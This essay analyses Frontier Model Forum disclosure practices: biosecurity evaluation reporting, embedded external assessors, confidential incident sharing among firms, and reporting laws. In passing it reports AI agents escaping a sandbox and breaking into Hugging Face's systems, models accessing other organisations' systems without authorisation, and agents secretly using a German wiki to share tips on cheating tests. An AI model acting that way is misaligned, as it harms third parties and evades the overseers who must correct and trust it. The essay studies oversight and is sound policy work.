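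All three companies belong to the Forum and published their reports after the March brief, OpenAI four weeks later and Google more than three months later. The brief calls for one example question from each benchmark, but Reed and colleagues found none in any of the reports. OpenAI may have had too little time to adapt, but the missing examples suggest that the brief had little immediate effect on the firms whose thinking it reflects.

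The study covers only three reports from a few months of 2025, and STREAM covers only benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. For the other kinds of test, Epoch AI found too little information to interpret the results. Uplift studies come closer than any question-and-answer test to measuring whether a model would help a real attacker, but the Forum would keep their detailed methods within trusted networks or entirely private, so its tiers would add little of the missing information.

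### Model reports in 2026

The evidence on newer reports is piecemeal, but some developers clearly publish more than the Forum's public tier calls for. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says that the developer ran Beam's biological tests at the highest reasoning effort, with up to 65,536 tokens (short pieces of text) per response, and repeated each automated benchmark three times. It also names the software that ran the multi-step tasks. The Forum would mostly restrict such detail to trusted networks. The developer concluded that Beam has only a "Limited" effect on biological weapons risk, which is the sort of inability claim for which some experts wanted more openness.

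Reports from the Forum's members vary in how much they disclose. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders generally cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal test software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers don't have. Yet Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about test contamination and comparisons between models. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of OpenAI's report on that model, Zvi Mowshowitz also noted that the report lacked many things that Anthropic's reports contain.

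*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* makes the more serious charge that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, likely the best model in the world in several areas, without safety tests. Reporting tiers do not help in such a case, since they apply only to tests a company has run.

Forum members nevertheless scored higher on information sharing than their rivals in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Of the nine companies graded, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+, while the five outside the Forum each got a D or D-. This is evidence against the idea that membership lowers firms to a poor common standard, but the firms that joined may already have been more open.

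### Outside assessors

If the public cannot see the details of a test, somebody independent could examine them on its behalf. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the technical report from that August, describes three functions for such people:

- **Confirmation:** they check the developer's own work by re-running tests, reviewing the methods or following the reasoning from the results to the safety claim.
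- **Robustness:** they test the model with methods of their own choosing, or try to break its safeguards.
- **Supplementation:** they contribute expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example to design a test in a specialised field.

Supplementation is more like consultancy than oversight, and the Forum acknowledges that it focuses less on evaluating safety claims. The Forum also allows some open-ended testing by the company's own staff, if they are independent enough of the teams whose work they check.

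The Forum says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for intellectual property such as training data and model weights. Restricting access to weights is ordinary good security, because every additional copy increases the risk of theft. The rule works less well for documents, because an assessor checking a company's reasoning may need evidence the company thought irrelevant, and can't ask for a memo without knowing it exists. The Forum doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, which in practice leaves the decision to the developer.

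The Forum lists "protocols for sharing findings" among the things the field still has to develop. It does not recommend that assessors have a right to publish what they find.

The Forum also says that its report mainly describes "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards". Strictly speaking, then, it set no standard for outside assessment, low or otherwise, but a description of what the leading firms do can easily become the norm. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) defines third-party assessments in nearly the same words as the Forum, including the phrase "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". OpenAI is a member of the Forum, so either could have taken the wording from the other.

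### The agreements of autumn 2026

A year later, two members offered assessors much more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) explains why some assessors had asked for it. Outsiders often got access only to the finished model, shortly before release. By then a company may have been using the model internally for months, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research wanted assessors inside the company with the same access as employees.

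On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Sizov (2026), quoting the announcement for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

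METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on withheld material, using a version of an Anthropic risk report with five passages that the public version leaves out. The right to comment on redactions is especially useful for disclosure because readers can learn whether an independent expert thinks a redaction is justified, which is close to what STREAM's third-party statements would achieve. However, Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

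OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These terms are still a clear improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

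The OpenAI pilots are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will have six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but pointed out that the scheme gives evaluators less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

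Anthropic and OpenAI have both gone beyond the Forum's 2025 report, and Anthropic has gone further. Each company negotiated its own terms. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Developing such standards falls within the Forum's first mandate.

So far, these agreements do little for the biological tests that the reporting tiers cover. Apollo Research is checking whether models try to subvert their own controls, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, but has not announced the same access for it as for METR. SecureBio says it will keep publishing reports independently of developers when this helps transparency. It had access to GPT-5.5 for one week for its report on that model.

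## Sharing information among firms and with governments

The reporting tiers and the assessors' agreements cover planned tests. Developers also learn of dangers unexpectedly, for example when a user finds a way past a model's safeguards or when a model does something nobody asked for. Rival models often have similar weaknesses, so one firm's warning can help protect the others. Since March 2025, the Forum has run a private channel for members to exchange such warnings.

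### The agreement of March 2025

All the Forum's members signed the voluntary agreement behind this channel. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the firms' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It had also tested the idea on material that two members were publishing anyway, alerting researchers at the other firms when Anthropic described several jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and when OpenAI reported on threats it had detected.

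The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who might be behind an attack and how it works.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action by the model.

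The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) limits recipients to using shared information for nine safety and security purposes, such as improving their safeguards, designing tests or fixing vulnerabilities in their own systems. A firm may not, for example, use a rival's warning about the biology capabilities of the rival's model to build a better product for biologists.

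These limits matter for antitrust law as well as for trade secrets. Six competitors who swapped details of unreleased models could use the exchange to coordinate their launches or prices. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it describes them only in general terms. The law itself may not be settled. Chris Meserole told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that firms need clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

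None of the nine purposes is to warn the public or a regulator. If a member learned through the channel about a serious danger at a rival, it would therefore seem to have no right under the agreement to tell anyone who is not a party to it.

### What members have shared

The Forum reported on the first year of the agreement in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published on 16 February 2026. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May, it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

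Outsiders can verify almost none of this. The Forum did not say how many warnings its members have shared or whether all six contribute, and it did not give an example of a flaw that a firm fixed because of a warning. It has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but not the number of warnings or how quickly firms acted on them. The published evidence shows that a channel exists and that the Forum considers it useful.

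Members also have a commercial reason to cooperate against what Meserole called "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. When a developer does this at industrial scale and against the owner's terms of service, it can transfer much of the stronger model's ability without its safeguards. Meserole told the subcommittee that foreign rivals could use such copies to attack the United States and criminals could misuse any copies released openly. He asked for legal guidance specifically on distillation, which suggests that members share information about it or want to.

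The security argument is reasonable, but copying also costs the original developers money. Firms can use information about who is copying a model to protect both security and revenue, so it is especially hard for outsiders to check whether firms follow the rule to use it only for safety.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguished three activities that it thought people often confuse. Suppose a developer discovers a prompt that makes its model give dangerous advice about chemicals. Warning other firms so that they can check their own models is **information sharing**, which is usually voluntary and runs in several directions. If somebody has used the prompt and people have been hurt, the developer may have to notify an authority. This is **incident reporting**, which is usually one-way and required by law. **Incident response** means blocking the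 prompt, finding out what went wrong and limiting the damage.

The Frontier Model Forum deals only with sharing information among firms. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, it stated that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting", though it had views on how governments should design such reporting.

The Frontier Model Forum wants reportable incidents to be defined narrowly, with concrete thresholds or categories of harm. It argues that if the definition is too broad, regulators will receive so many reports that they miss the important ones, and that if it is vague, companies will interpret it differently and their reports won't be comparable. The Forum would leave near misses and early warning signs mostly to voluntary sharing. It also wants the companies that would have to report to help write the definitions, which would give them a say in how much they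 must disclose.

The Forum did not propose a deadline in days. It argued that if a report must explain the root cause or the full impact, a short deadline will lead companies to submit unreliable accounts. This is a good argument against requiring a finished analysis within days, but a law can still require prompt notice with a few facts and leave the explanation for later.

The Forum's third concern is that voluntary sharing might trigger a duty to report. Firms will tell their rivals less if they expect a regulator to learn everything they share. For example, if a reporting deadline runs from the day a firm discovers an incident, a message to five competitors is evidence of when it knew. But the remedy has to be narrow. A government could promise that sharing a warning creates no new duty, while still requiring a report on any event that would have been reportable anyway. The Forum recommended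 scoping voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting carefully, but did not spell out that difference.

### Legal deadlines

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

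California's deadline leaves time for some analysis, and its definition of a reportable incident is narrow, much as the Forum would like. According to KQED, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. OpenAI had no duty under that law to report one of the most serious incidents of the year to California, although it disclosed the breach publicly within days of Hugging Face's announcement.

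New York's 72-hour deadline is the harder one to reconcile with the Forum's advice. The difficulty depends on what the first report must contain. Three days is ample time to tell an authority that something has happened, but if the report must also explain why, firms would have very little time to find out.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) gives the limits as 15 days, or two for the most severe cases. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Act doesn't define precisely how serious an incident must be before developers have to report it. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", though the EU's AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

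### An incident that OpenAI disclosed late

An earlier episode shows how the voluntary approach can work in practice. In spring 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming, as a message board. Over about two months they made more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips on cheating in the tests. The public learned of this on 4 September, when Reuters reported it along with findings by the Nightingale Collective, a group of AI safety researchers.

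OpenAI has not said when it found out. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, the researchers' report indicates that the company knew by 21 June and apparently intervened, because the agents stopped posting the next day. The evidence Nolan describes is that visitors with links to OpenAI web addresses came to the wiki shortly before the activity stopped. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The evidence for the June date is circumstantial, but it and the Reuters account independently indicate that OpenAI knew well before September.

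If the June date is right, 75 days passed before the public heard, five times as long as California allows for a report to the state. But Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

Here is what is known about whom OpenAI told:

- **The public:** OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports.
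- **The European Commission:** it confirmed on 7 September that it had a report from OpenAI, but would not say when the report had arrived. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) adds that the Commission was investigating.
- **Congress:** after the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer.
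- **Other Forum members:** none of these accounts mentions the Forum's channel, and nothing in them shows that OpenAI used it.

OpenAI may still have warned its rivals, but the channel is confidential, so an outsider cannot find out whether it did. The agreement would probably have allowed a warning, since autonomous behaviour by models is one of its examples of a concerning capability, but it didn't oblige OpenAI to give one.

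OpenAI said in its defence that the episode was similar to misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended) it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. Its spokesperson also denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. In a post on X quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for when and how to share misalignment incidents.

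The second defence is awkward for the Forum, because OpenAI had been a member for three years and the Forum had published its brief on this subject four months earlier. The brief provided for voluntary sharing of incidents like this one, which hurt nobody and might have counted as a near miss. If OpenAI had followed that advice fully, five other companies might have learned about the wiki in June, but the public would still not have known about it.

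Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the EU code OpenAI had signed sets deadlines, but not for this kind of event. So the gap extends beyond voluntary rules. On 16 September OpenAI tried to fill it with its own policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose such behaviour. OpenAI released it with six reports on cases from the previous six months. The policy goes further than anything the Forum had recommended, but OpenAI can change it at any time.

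### For and against a closed channel

The main argument for secrecy is that engineers are more likely to admit that a safeguard has failed if regulators, competitors or plaintiffs' lawyers won't use the admission against them. The Forum argues that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear those consequences. Secrecy also helps with security, because a working jailbreak may affect several companies' models and the firms need to fix it before attackers hear about it. A small group of specialists can exchange the details more safely than a large one.

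Secrecy also has drawbacks, despite the Forum's arguments for it. Developers outside the Forum, such as xAI and Mistral AI, may have the same flaws and get no warning. In February, the Forum said it intended to pilot sharing with other frontier developers. In May, it was still working on this and exploring what to share with governments, though sharing with governments has been part of its mandate since 2023.

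Meserole told Congress that many developers already have voluntary channels with US agencies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he advised strengthening these instead of creating new ones. Researchers, journalists and the public have no such channels, so they depend on a company choosing to disclose information or on someone finding the evidence independently, as the Nightingale Collective did.

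Some of the Forum's members have disclosed incidents publicly. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A closed channel therefore doesn't prevent a firm from disclosing incidents publicly, but it doesn't help outsiders when a firm decides not to.

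The Forum could publish more while keeping the details private. It cites aviation as an industry to learn from. In the United States, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, removes identifying information, and publishes the reports in a searchable database. Because the Forum has six members, removing a company's name might not hide which one had the problem, but the Forum could publish yearly totals by type of flaw, which would reveal little.

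### The White House accord

Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House on 29 September 2026, three weeks after the wiki incident became public. The accord has four layers: a company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

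Under those four layers, the auditor's reports go only to the company's board, and the company doesn't have to share the findings with the public or a government. This is weaker on disclosure than Anthropic's agreement with METR, which lets METR publish its findings. The accord acknowledges that its measures might eventually become law.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety, which is roughly the Forum's first mandate. But two Forum members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign.

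Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not specifying who may carry out the audits, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a rigorous auditor and another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules on who qualifies, but the accord does leave these questions open. Desai also wants customers and regulators to be able to learn from the reports what the auditor examined and left out.

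Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. In a poll that month, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

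### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could do more for disclosure than the accord. It would set standards for tests, incident reports and auditors, and work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, according to Li Jia (2026), who relayed The Information's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

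Rules for incident reports would address the gap that OpenAI complained of in September, and certifying auditors would answer part of Desai's criticism. But the published plans don't specify who would receive the reports. Sending them only to the Authority would create a second closed channel, though with better rules, while sending them to the public or a regulator could fill the gap that the wiki incident exposed.

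According to Li, the three companies want the Authority to have more power to enforce its rules than the Forum, and its planners were still discussing whether it should test models itself. Some planners doubt that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some of this testing for the US government, has enough resources. The working group had discussed METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. The Forum could continue to run its private exchange alongside the Authority.

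Membership is another open question. Li reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry fear that the rules would become a barrier for competitors who did not help write them. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them.

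A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding a new organisation, and that this one might not solve the problem either.
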